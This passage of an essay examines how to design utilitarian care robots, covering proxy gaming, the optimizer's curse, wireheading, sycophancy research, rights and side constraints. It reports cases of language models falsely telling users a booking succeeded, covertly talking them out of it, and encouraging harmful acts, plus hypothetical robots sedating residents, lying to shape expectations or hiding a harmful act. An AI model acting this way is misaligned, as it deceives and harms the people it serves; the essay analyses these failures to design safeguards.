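None of these three projects derives its rules or exceptions from happiness. The two on exceptions aim to match human judgment, and the robot constitutions draw on injuries and on what people consider undesirable. Injuries are part of unhappiness, but rules based on them alone would leave out most pleasures. For example, a robot whose rules came only from hospital reports might refuse to bring the father a cup of hot tea.

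To derive a rule from Mill's principle, a designer would compare what happens with and without it:

value of a rule = Σ (how often a situation occurs) × (expected happiness with the rule − expected happiness without it)

Suppose a cup of tea gives 2 units of happiness and a scald takes away 100. For someone with steady hands and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a scald, each cup adds 2 − 0.01 = 1.99 units on average, so a ban on hot drinks would lose 1,990 units for every thousand cups. For someone with a bad tremor and a 1 in 20 chance, the average is 2 − 5 = −3, so the ban would prevent a loss of 3,000. The best simple rule is to serve hot tea only when the chance of a scald is below 1 in 50. Hospital reports could help a designer estimate that chance, but not how much people enjoy their tea.

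## Preventing the robot from gaming the measure or changing people to fit it

Whether a robot calculates on the spot or follows its manufacturer's rules, either the robot or the manufacturer has to rank options by how happy they seem to make people. The ranking relies on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity such as smiles or ratings that stands in for happiness. An option can rank first because it makes people happy or because the proxy overestimates how happy it makes them, so a robot that always takes the top option will tend to choose overestimated ones.

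### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a camera gives the robot a happiness score for each activity it could offer the nurse's father in the evening. An ordinary evening counts as 0. The real happiness of the activities follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3. The camera adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4. On average, the activity with the highest score then has these values:

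| Activities compared | Camera's score | Real happiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 |

The camera's errors for any one activity average zero, but choosing the activity with the highest score introduces a bias. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this bias the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

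With these numbers, the curse is fairly harmless. The father still gains when the robot considers more activities, and the usual correction for a noisy sensor removes the gap. *k* is 9 ÷ (9 + 16) = 0.36, and 0.36 × 16.2 = 5.8.

The correction fails if the camera's score is completely wrong for a few activities. Suppose 1 in 1,000 activities scores 100 but makes the father miserable, with a happiness of −20. The robot has a 1% chance of finding such an activity among ten and a 63% chance among a thousand, and it will choose one whenever it finds one. A faster computer that let the robot consider more activities would make the father worse off, because his average happiness is 2.5 with ten activities, 2.2 with a hundred and −10.5 with a thousand.

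### Hibbard's smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then use what these machines learned as the values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, criticised this in a draft book chapter, asking whether a powerful enough machine would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

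Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the objection contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered in an email that the machine gets its idea of a smile from labelled examples. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody labels one "not a smile". His essay *Magical Categories* adds that a rule accepting such smileys and a rule rejecting them can fit the same training examples equally well. It illustrates this with a possibly untrue story about an army program that learned to spot camouflaged tanks. The program classified 100 new photographs perfectly, then failed the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the program had learned to recognise the weather.

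Hibbard was right that recognising smileys is an easy problem, and a designer who has thought of them can add them to the training data. But Yudkowsky also objected that a machine that knew exactly what a human smile is could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. It would have seemed well behaved earlier, when it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Hibbard's reply confuses what a machine can distinguish with what its score rewards, which are separate parts of the program.

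Hibbard revised the plan several times. In a 2004 version, the machine would keep relearning what happiness looks like, guided by whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky replied that it could then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) replaced immediate pleasure with long-term life satisfaction. Hibbard also noticed that the machine might improve its score by causing the deaths of people it could not console, so he proposed counting the dead as maximally unhappy. That removes this incentive, but it gives the machine a reason to keep dying people alive however much they suffer.

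Hibbard (2015) conceded in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the 2001 plan might lead machines to "alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". The new design simulates each person as they are today and has the simulated person explore a possible future and rate it from 0 to 1. The machine gains nothing by changing what people will value later, because only their present values count.

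### A very powerful pleasure maximiser

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a genie that enforces any moral theory, with great precision, throughout the universe. They then ask what a similarly powerful machine might do with various goals:

| Goal | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Most human pleasure, defined by brain activity | Drugs or surgery make every sensation, or just lying on the ground, as pleasant as possible |
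| Highest reward signals in any mind | Trillions of tiny digital minds, each with its signal at maximum |
| Least human suffering | A painless death for everyone |
| Most satisfied desires | People rewired to want only to lie on the ground |

Muehlhauser and Helm name two premises behind such cases. *Superpower* means the machine can reshape the world by methods nobody expects, and *literalness* means it follows its exact instructions without common sense. The cases also require a machine that keeps maximising instead of stopping when things are good enough. Muehlhauser and Helm set aside machines that only maximise their own reward, since these might seize control of the reward signal instead.

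A household robot has no such power, but if its goal is to keep an old man calm, it could sedate him with only the key to the medicine cabinet. A robot controlled by a language model is less likely to take the goal so literally, since the model can explain why sedating him all day would be wrong. But if its training rewards calm faces, the score still doesn't distinguish a sedated man from a contented one.

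If the digital minds really feel pleasure, and pleasure is all that matters, the machine has not misunderstood its goal by taking it too literally. Anyone who dislikes the result has to object to the goal itself. Mill could object to it and still keep happiness as the standard, because he ranked pleasures by quality and thought a happy life contained many different ones.

### Fooling the sensor

A robot that scores camera readings could raise its score by propping a photograph of the smiling father in front of the lens. Researchers call this kind of failure *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains. In his 2015 book, Hibbard recommends scoring the robot's model of the world instead of its raw readings. If the robot had placed the photograph, its model would still represent the father as unhappy, so the photograph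 would not raise its score. The method is only as reliable as the model, and Hibbard gives the example of a machine that shoots itself in the head because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

If the sensor is a person who gives ratings, the robot can fool that person by lying. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. In one task, a user asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

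The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model being trained stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. That is arguably worse, since users may never notice they were being steered, whereas they will eventually discover that they have no ticket.

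### Pleasing people now

A robot can also give people real pleasure that harms them later. Comedy is a mild case. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025) describes a robot comedian, developed by Heather Knight, that tracked the audience's reaction to each line with cameras and used it to choose the next joke. In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adapt a robot's jokes to its listener, with laughter and smiles as the reward. In *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), audience reactions change the personality of an AI stand-up act.

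A robot choosing among scripted jokes has few options and so little room to game the laughter, but the laughter can still mislead it. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* suggests that audiences may have judged the novelty of robot shows as well as the comedy. If so, a robot that learned from its first show would overestimate how much audiences would laugh at later ones, as the novelty wore off.

Language models have far more options, because they can write almost anything. In another of Williams and colleagues' tasks, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect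 the change. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent it, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

The model's written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A designer therefore can't conclude from a robot's utilitarian reasons that it is following Mill. The users were simulated, and the researchers say that only some real people would give such feedback. But if even 2% of a manufacturer's million customers did, its robots would harm 20,000 people.

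A milder case affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had held the flattery in check. The update did well in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the trial and released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later.

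People may not want flattery as much as this suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points respectively. Many of the clearest preferences for agreement came when the user was right. When the user made a mistaken moral claim, the margin was 23.4 points on a site where the public votes for its favourite answers, but −2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values. The kind of answer that wins approval therefore depends heavily on whom the designer asks and how.

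Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. This is a concern for a household robot, which will know its owners very well.

People can approve less of a robot when it is more accurate, even if it is polite. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to use one of four versions of an assistant, either to discuss policy or to get help with emails. In a separate test, simulated users pressed each version to accept wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering one. The human participants still found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, though the quality of their finished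 emails did not differ significantly. Extra flattery didn't raise ratings significantly above the ordinary version's, so a robot trained on satisfaction might stop at moderate flattery, but it would not become more accurate.

First impressions also fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Some versions acted like a friend and others were distant. On a scale from 0 to 100, people initially found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. A designer who relied on the first day's ratings would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold.

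### Changing what people want or expect

In the same trial, people became more attached to the friendly versions even while enjoying them less. They were sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. If a robot measured its success by how often the father asked for its company, it would score well by making him dependent on it.

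The robot could also raise the score by lowering his expectations. Suppose a visit from his daughter is worth 10 units and has an 80% chance of happening, so he expects 8. At breakfast the robot falsely tells him that the chance is only 20%, and he now expects 2. By Daswani and Leike's definition, which measures happiness against expectation, he loses 6 units at breakfast and gains 6 on average at dinner. The loss and the average gain cancel, but a robot that reads his face only at dinner will count the lie as a success.

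Suppose instead that the robot gradually changes the father until he no longer misses his friends and is delighted by television. His pleasure is real and lasting. A hedonist, for whom pleasure is the only good, seems to have no reason to call this a failure.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) tests this view with an imaginary *experience machine*. You float in a tank while electrodes make you believe you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things, not just have the experience of doing them. Muehlhauser and Helm similarly take our dislike of worlds full of artificial pleasure as evidence that we also value things other than pleasure.

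A hedonist can reply that people refuse because they distrust the machine or prefer what they are used to. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave. In the simplest version, slightly under half chose to stay. Far fewer would have stayed if everyone wanted contact with reality most, but the result also suggests that many people care about more than pleasure.

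It is unclear from Mill's text how he would answer Nozick's experience machine. He thought people desire virtue for its own sake because "the consciousness of it is a pleasure", and the machine could supply that consciousness. On Brink's reading, happiness is the use of one's higher capacities, so a false memory of writing a novel would not count. But someone in the machine could still do real mathematics, which uses those capacities. Mill's competent judges can't settle this either, since nobody has lived both lives.

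Mill has a better answer when the robot changes someone's desires. He distinguished happiness from contentment and pointed out that a being with low capacities for enjoyment has the best chance of fully satisfying them. The father in front of his television may be only content. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill wrote that men wanted in a wife "not a forced slave but a willing one", and had used women's education to produce this willingness. He did not think the willingness made the arrangement acceptable.

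Yet Mill also thought that a happy life depends on learning "not to expect more from life than it is capable of bestowing". A robot that helps the father accept that he will never hike again follows Mill's advice, because it brings his expectations closer to the truth. A reasonable test is whether he would keep the new attitude after learning exactly how the robot produced it.

### Which safeguards help?

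The simplest safeguard is to use several measures. If the robot averages four measures with independent errors, the typical error falls from 4 to 2. The top-scoring activity out of a thousand then has an average score of 11.7 and a real value of 8.1, so the gap between score and value falls from 10.4 to 3.6. An activity that scores 100 on the camera and −20 on the other three measures averages 10, so the robot could still choose it sometimes. The robot should therefore also reject options on which its measures disagree widely. But a sedated man looks calm, has a steady pulse and may say that he feels fine, so every measure could be wrong at once.

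Delayed ratings catch pleasures that people later regret. Ashton Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer an optional mode and judge it by outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. To avoid paternalism, the mode would let users choose whether the assistant obeys, thinks with them or challenges them, and users could overrule it. But the longer the designer waits for a rating, the harder it is to tell which conversation caused the outcome. The father's memory is also unreliable, and if ratings are a month apart, the robot has a month to influence the next one, so somebody other than the robot should ask him for it.

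A designer can also make the robot uncertain about its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. If two rules fit the training data but only one counts molecular smileys as smiles, the robot can keep both and avoid actions the two rules rate differently.

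Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to ask before it acts, as in the thermostat example. But the father's answer is one more measurement, and the robot may learn to phrase the question so that he says yes.

Hibbard's 2015 design limits the robot's influence by judging every future by people's present values. This removes the reward for rewiring the father, but it might also stop the robot from introducing him to a choir that he would come to love. It also conflicts with Mill's test, which requires a judge who has experienced both lives, because the father today has experienced only one. His later self can't judge either if the change has destroyed his ability to enjoy the old life. The design also relies on simulated people, and a robot searching thousands of futures will find those that the simulations rate too highly. Restricting how the robot may influence people seems more practical.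 For example, it could be allowed to invite the father to the choir but forbidden to drug, deceive or flatter him into going.

The robot could also pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of always taking the top one. Jessica Taylor proposed this design, called a *quantilizer*, in 2016. If there are a thousand activities and on average one fools the camera, picking from the top hundred gives the father about 2.9 units, compared with −10.5 for always picking the top one. If no activity fools the camera, he gets about 3.2 units from the quantilizer instead of 5.8 from the top activity. That is a reasonable loss in a home, where the worst outcomes are much worse than a dull evening.

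*AI safety engineering through introduction of self-reference into felicific calculus*, by Majot and Yampolskiy, suggests giving machines Bentham's method of adding up pleasures and pains, together with artificial pain, pleasure and empathy. If the robot's pain is only a number, the robot could game it like any other score, and blocking the signal may be easier than treating people well. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* concludes that this kind of tampering, called wireheading, remains an unsolved problem for sufficiently capable self-improving machines.

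If the robot really feels the pain, the problem is moral as well as technical. *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents* (2017) warns that people could torture such machines, and that the capacity to suffer could make the machines less predictable. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent pain, notes that on most views, a being that can have experiences such as pain has welfare. Representing pain is not the same as feeling it, but if the robot did feel pain, a designer following Mill would have to count its suffering alongside the father's.

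## Protecting individuals from being sacrificed for the total

A robot that measured happiness perfectly and did not alter people's desires could still treat someone terribly, because harming one person may produce a larger gain for others. In the standard example, a doctor kills a healthy patient and uses the organs to save five people. If the six lives are about equally happy, operating produces more total happiness than not operating.

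Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, asks whether such cases are a reason not to build utilitarian robots, and takes most examples from the 2004 film *I, Robot*. In the film, a computer called VIKI must obey Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. VIKI applies the law to humanity as a whole, predicts that people will destroy themselves, and sends robots to take control of them. Grau points out that nothing in the film suggests the prediction is wrong. The audience is still supposed to side with Del Spooner, the detective who fights the robots.

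### A rescue at 45% or 11%

Spooner hates robots because one saved him instead of a drowning girl when it could rescue only one of them. It had a 45% chance of saving him and an 11% chance of saving her. Spooner thinks 11% was "more than enough".

If both lives count the same, the robot chose correctly. To reverse the choice, the girl's life must be worth *v* times Spooner's, where:

0.11 × *v* > 0.45, so *v* > 0.45 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 4.1

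Grau suggests how a utilitarian might reach such a figure. The girl has more years ahead of her, is probably capable of more joy than the grumpy Spooner, and may have more people to mourn her. If he has 40 years left and she has 75, her life is worth only 1.9 times his. If she would also enjoy each year twice as much, the ratio is 3.75, which is still too low. Her family's grief would have to count for as much as about 14 of Spooner's years to make up the difference. That is quite plausible for two bereaved parents, so a robot that counted happiness instead of lives might well have swum to the girl.

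Grau doubts that a better calculation would satisfy Spooner, who is offended that the robot calculated at all. Spooner's objection resembles one made by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a man able to save either his wife or a stranger. If the man saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". Williams believed that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity, because it asks them to set aside the commitments that make their lives their own. Telling the man not to calculate doesn't remove the problem, since the theory would then excuse his devotion only because devoted husbands are good for general happiness.

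Grau finds this objection powerful against human utilitarians but weak against robots, because a robot has no wife, and it has no projects unless somebody builds it to have them. Grau adds that it might be wrong to give a robot a life of its own and then require it to sacrifice that life to impartial calculation. This seems right, although the robot's owner does have attachments. The nurse would be appalled if her robot left her father in a burning flat because the neighbour had a slightly better chance of survival.

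### The separateness of persons

John Rawls's objection, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), concerns the people a utilitarian's actions affect, so a designer can't avoid it by building the robot differently. A woman may sensibly accept a painful operation to gain ten healthy years, because she both suffers and benefits. Rawls argued that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society as if it were one person, and that utilitarianism therefore "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The organ donor's death benefits five other people, and nothing compensates the donor.

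Grau concludes that designers should not build robots that act as utilitarians towards humans. A utilitarian can answer that taxes and quarantines also make some people worse off for the benefit of others, without compensation, and few people think they are always unjust. The disagreement is therefore about which losses nobody may impose, and Rawls's remark alone isn't enough to determine that.

Grau accepts utilitarianism in dealings among robots, provided that they can feel but lack individual identities. He models this on a position that Robert Nozick described but did not finally endorse, which allows people to sacrifice an animal, but not a person, for a greater total benefit. Mill's principle makes no such distinction, because it includes the happiness of animals and people in the same total.

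### What Mill can offer the victim

Mill thought that his principle supported rights. He defined a right as "something which society ought to defend me in the possession of", and the only reason he gave for why society ought to was general utility. Violating a right hurts a particular person, and there is a good case for punishing whoever does it. Rights mainly protect security, which Mill considered the most vital of all interests. People can do without most good things, but without security they can't rely on having anything beyond the present moment.

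Counting security changes the calculation in the organ donor case. Suppose each life is worth 1,000 units of happiness, so the operation gains 4,000. If a million people learn that hospital robots do this, and the fear reduces each person's happiness by 0.01 units, the total loss is 10,000 units. This is more than the operation gains, so the robot should leave the patient alone.

But that loss occurs only if people find out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 1,000, and the operation again does more good than harm. By this calculation, the robot should operate whenever the chance is below 40%, and it has a reason to hide what it did. Mill's argument works much better for the manufacturer, because a secret shared by thousands of robots is unlikely to be kept.

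The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways for Mill to reconcile rights with general happiness. One treats rights as secondary principles, which people should follow unless doing so is clearly worse or two rights conflict. Another treats them as protection for especially important goods. The donor's life would then outrank any number of small conveniences, but the five patients' lives are also at stake, and conflicts between equally important goods are settled by the greatest happiness principle. On a third account, a person has a right to whatever society ought to protect for them. The encyclopedia objects that this is backwards, since the donor's right to his life is the reason society should protect it.

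The harm principle in *On Liberty* gives individuals less protection than it seems to. Mill wrote that society may use force against someone only "to prevent harm to others". This could mean stopping that person from harming others, or preventing harm to others whatever its cause. Mill approved of compelling people to testify in court and to rescue those in danger, which fits the second reading better. Under that reading, the harm principle doesn't rule out taking a kidney from an unwilling donor, since this also prevents harm to someone else.

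Mill's theory probably protects individuals well enough in almost every case a household robot will meet, since a robot that concludes a murder would be beneficial is much more likely to have made a mistake. The theory does not protect them well enough if violating a right really would raise total happiness, even after counting the fear it would cause and the people who would imitate it. An act utilitarian then has no reason to respect the right. A rule utilitarian can still refuse to violate it, but faces Smart's objection that keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good is rule-worship.

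### When the robot knows best

VIKI also controls people for their own good, which Mill opposed. He held that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for forcing them to do anything, though others may reason with them, persuade them or plead with them.

Mill's two explicit reasons against paternalism are that rulers abuse such power and that people usually know their own good better than rulers do. Both reasons may be weaker for a robot, because it has no ambitions of its own (though its manufacturer might) and may know more about the risks than its owner does. Grau similarly notes that people resent paternalism partly because those who practise it tend to be wrong, while VIKI, in the film, apparently isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither of Mill's explicit reasons counts against paternalism that succeeds. It finds a stronger reason in the view that happiness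 consists partly in running one's own life, which makes it hard to benefit people by overruling them.

Suppose the nurse's father wants to climb to the attic for some old photographs. The trip would add 2 units to his happiness, but a 1 in 100 chance of a fall subtracts 3, so the expected total is −1. Blocking the stairs scores 0, so a robot that counts only these effects would block them. If being overruled in his own home would make him 2 units less happy, blocking scores −2 and the robot should let him go. But if the risk of falling doubles, the climb scores −4 and the robot should block the stairs after all. Counting self-determination as part of happiness therefore allows a large enough risk to outweigh it, whereas under Mill's stated rule, the robot could only warn him, argue with him or offer to fetch the photographs itself.

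Mill allowed exceptions to his rule. It doesn't cover children or adults who can't reason well enough to run their own lives, and it doesn't let anyone sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his liberty to give it up. He also thought anyone may grab a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. A robot may therefore catch the father's arm at a broken stair.

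### Side constraints and extra weight for the worse off

A designer who wants a firmer guarantee can add *side constraints*, limits that the robot may not trade against gains in happiness. Nozick, who named them, distinguished constraints from goals. A robot with the goal of minimising killings would kill one person to stop someone else from killing two, but a robot under a constraint against killing would not. Asimov's first law blurs this distinction because it also forbids allowing harm through inaction, which VIKI can use to justify harming some people to protect others.

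In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker propose a machine that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, but only from those that pass two tests.

The first test is *generalization*. The agent must be able to believe rationally that its reasons would still apply if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Stealing a watch because you want one and can get away with it fails this test, since shops would install better security if everyone did it. The second test is respect for *autonomy*, which forbids interfering with another person's ethical plans without informed consent. Pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car he hasn't noticed passes, because he planned to cross only if no cars were coming.

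The autonomy test allows a surprising amount of risk. In another example, a driver must brake for a pedestrian although a car is following closely. Braking passes the test because the driver behind might escape injury, and Kim and colleagues require only that this be possible, however unlikely. An action with a 90% chance of injuring someone could therefore pass, and only the later utility calculation would count against it. A robot maker should add a limit on the probability of serious harm.

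The robot could also keep adding up happiness but give more weight to people who are worse off. Kim and colleagues mention a version inspired by Rawls, which makes the worst-off person as happy as possible, but they consider ordinary addition close enough for many practical purposes. A milder version adds the square roots of people's happiness, like the rule that roughly fitted Layard and Oparina's survey. Both versions protect unhappy people, but those are not always the people at risk of being sacrificed. In the transplant case, the five dying patients are very badly off, so giving them extra weight could strengthen the argument for killing the donor.

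### From Jeremy to Ross's duties

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson moved on from Jeremy, their utilitarian program, partly because of such cases. In *Robot Be Good* (2010), they say that adding up pleasure can lead to sacrificing an individual for the majority. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they also object that utilitarianism conflicts with justice, because what people deserve depends on what they have done, and a utilitarian considers only future consequences.

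They turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, whose most innovative idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), was the *prima facie duty*, which is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross's list includes keeping promises, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross observes that an ordinary man who keeps a promise thinks "much more of the past than of the future". No ranking of the duties holds in every situation, as Michigan Tech's *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* points out, so a programmer who uses Ross's list still has to decide how to weigh the duties against each other.

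The Andersons tried to learn how to weigh duties against each other from ethicists' verdicts. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. He understands that he risks complications, which would not be severe. The Andersons score each option on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, as they do for EthEl, their medication reminder. Accepting his refusal gets (−1, −1, 2) and trying to change his mind gets (1, 1, −1). The totals are 0 and 1, so adding the scores favours trying to change his mind, but the Andersons report that medical ethicists would accept the refusal.

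This matters for EthEl's reminders. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* simply adds the three scores when it describes them. The table follows that method and assumes that, as the danger grows, the score for staying silent falls by as much as the score for reminding rises.

| Time since the missed dose | Remind her | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | (0, 0, −1) = −1 | (0, 0, 2) = 2 |
| Longer | (1, 1, −1) = 1 | (−1, −1, 2) = 0 |
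| Longer still | (2, 2, −1) = 3 | (−2, −2, 2) = −2 |

The scores in the middle row are the same as in the antibiotic case, so a robot that adds them would speak up where the ethicists would respect the patient's decision. The Andersons' program instead subtracts one option's scores from the other's, duty by duty, and checks whether the differences reach minimums it has learned from examples. After it learned from 4 of the 18 possible cases, its answers in the other 14 were correct by the ethicists' standard. Under its rule, the program never challenges a fully autonomous refusal. If the patient has merely forgotten the pill, a reminder doesn't override any decision.

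The Andersons put the learned rule into a Nao robot. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm and benefit at stake, and how long each takes to develop. Nao brings the medicine, decides when to remind the patient and emails the overseer if necessary. *Robot Be Good* words the rule differently. In its version, the robot should challenge a patient whenever accepting the decision would fail to prevent harm, whether or not the decision is autonomous. Taken literally, this would have Nao argue with the religious patient. The magazine may only have shortened the rule, but a programmer who copied this version would build a robot that challenges patients more often.

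Later versions weigh more duties. In slides published by Internet2 (2017), the Andersons score six actions on seven duties, including staying charged and preventing a patient from lying still too long. In one situation, charging, giving a reminder and looking for another task all total −1, so the totals don't determine which to do, but the learned principle selects the reminder. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe using the method in a simulated and a real elder-care robot. Meier, Hein and colleagues offer similar advice for hospital staff in *METHAD*, whose algorithm covers a range of medical dilemmas.

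Kim and colleagues object to relying on experts, who often disagree and, according to one line of research, have much the same intuitions as everyone else. The Andersons would let machines act alone only where ethicists agree. With Berenz, they also argue that people agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. That claim is plausible for pill reminders, and a company could check it by asking several panels separately.

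Comstock would also start a machine with Ross's duties, but expects a well-informed one to outgrow them. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* borrows the philosopher Gary Varner's comparison of moral rules to the instruments that guide a pilot who can't see the runway. EthEl stops calculating when it reaches a result that contradicts a duty, whereas HedonMed, its imagined successor, would continue and act on the result.

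It's hard to see how anyone would know that a machine had reached this stage. If its calculations begin to contradict the duty not to harm patients, either the duty is out of date or the calculations are wrong, and the machine's confidence in its results doesn't show which. More information doesn't resolve Rawls's objection either, because a machine with perfect information could still calculate that killing the donor produces the most happiness. HedonMed would spare the donor if it applied the test that nobody may end up less happy, but not if it pursued the greatest good.

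### Opera at two in the morning

Suppose the nurse's father spends a month in a care home, where he plays opera records until two in the morning and keeps five neighbours awake. The home's robot can leave him alone, switch off the music at ten, or secretly put a sedative in his tea. If it switches off the music, he sings for an hour, more quietly than the records. The sedative leaves him groggy and unsteady the next day. The figures are invented levels of happiness.

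| Action | Father | Each neighbour | Total | Total of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 9 | 4 | 29 | 13.0 |
| Switch off the music | 5 | 6 | 35 | 14.5 |
| Sedate him | 1 | 7 | 36 | 14.2 |

**Pure summing.** The robot drugs the father's tea to gain 1 unit. It would switch off the music instead if there were more than a 5% chance that the neighbours would find out and lose 4 units each from worrying about their own tea. Under this design, any protection for the father depends on how the neighbours would react.

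Side constraints rule out sedating the resident, because sedation fails both of Kim and colleagues' tests. If every robot drugged the tea whenever it was useful, residents would stop drinking tea and the method would stop working. The sedative also interferes with everything the resident might have planned for the next day. The autonomy test protects only ethical plans, so switching off the music passes if playing it all night wrongly interferes with the neighbours' plans to sleep. The robot then switches off the music, and the home gives up 1 unit of happiness.

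Using square roots gives extra weight to the worse off. With this design, the robot also switches off the music, because the father would be so miserable under sedation. But if seven neighbours could hear him instead of five, sedation would have the higher score. The design gives up some total happiness for the sake of the worst off, and still doesn't guarantee that the father won't be sedated.

**Several duties.** Suppose the home promised him when he moved in that he could play his records whenever he liked. A simple version of this design adds up scores for each duty, though a program trained on ethicists' verdicts might weigh the duties differently.

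| Action | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy | Keep promises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Switch off the music | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Sedate him | −2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The robot leaves him alone, which produces 7 fewer units of happiness than sedating him would. Without the promise, the first two totals would be 0 and 1, and the robot would switch off the music. Ross would probably approve of letting the promise matter. However, the design loses sensitivity to the number of people harmed, because the lowest score for harm is −2 whether five neighbours lie awake or fifty.

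For a care home, the safest of these designs seems to be a few side constraints, with ordinary summing among the remaining actions. The constraints are a weakness when the stakes are very high, because they could stop the robot from sedating a violent resident even if that were the only way to save another's life. Nozick left open whether constraints should give way to prevent a catastrophe. A designer could let the robot break a constraint when the gain exceeds 1,000 units, but then enough small benefits could still justify drugging someone. In the opera case, sedating the father produces a gain over switching off the music equal to the number of neighbours minus 4, so the robot would drug him once more than 1,004 people could hear him.

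## Testing whether the robot follows the principle and makes people happier

Suppose the care home buys the robot with side constraints, and on its first night it switches off the opera at ten. To know whether the robot works, the manager has to find out whether it computed what its designer specified, whether its judgements are utilitarian and consistent from day to day, and whether the residents are any happier. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the others. The robot could maximise its score perfectly and still make people miserable because the score measures the wrong thing, and a toy that calculates nothing may cheer them up.

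### Checking the calculation

In a small enough world, a tester can find the best action by checking every possibility. If the robot has ten actions at each step and each has two possible outcomes, looking four steps ahead instead of ten leaves 20⁴ = 160,000 possible histories, which a computer can check in under a second. The tester can generate thousands of such worlds at random, solve each with separately written code, and record how much expected happiness the robot's choices lose compared with the best ones. The size of the loss matters more than the number of mistakes, since a robot that often loses 0.1 units of happiness is safer than one that occasionally loses 300.

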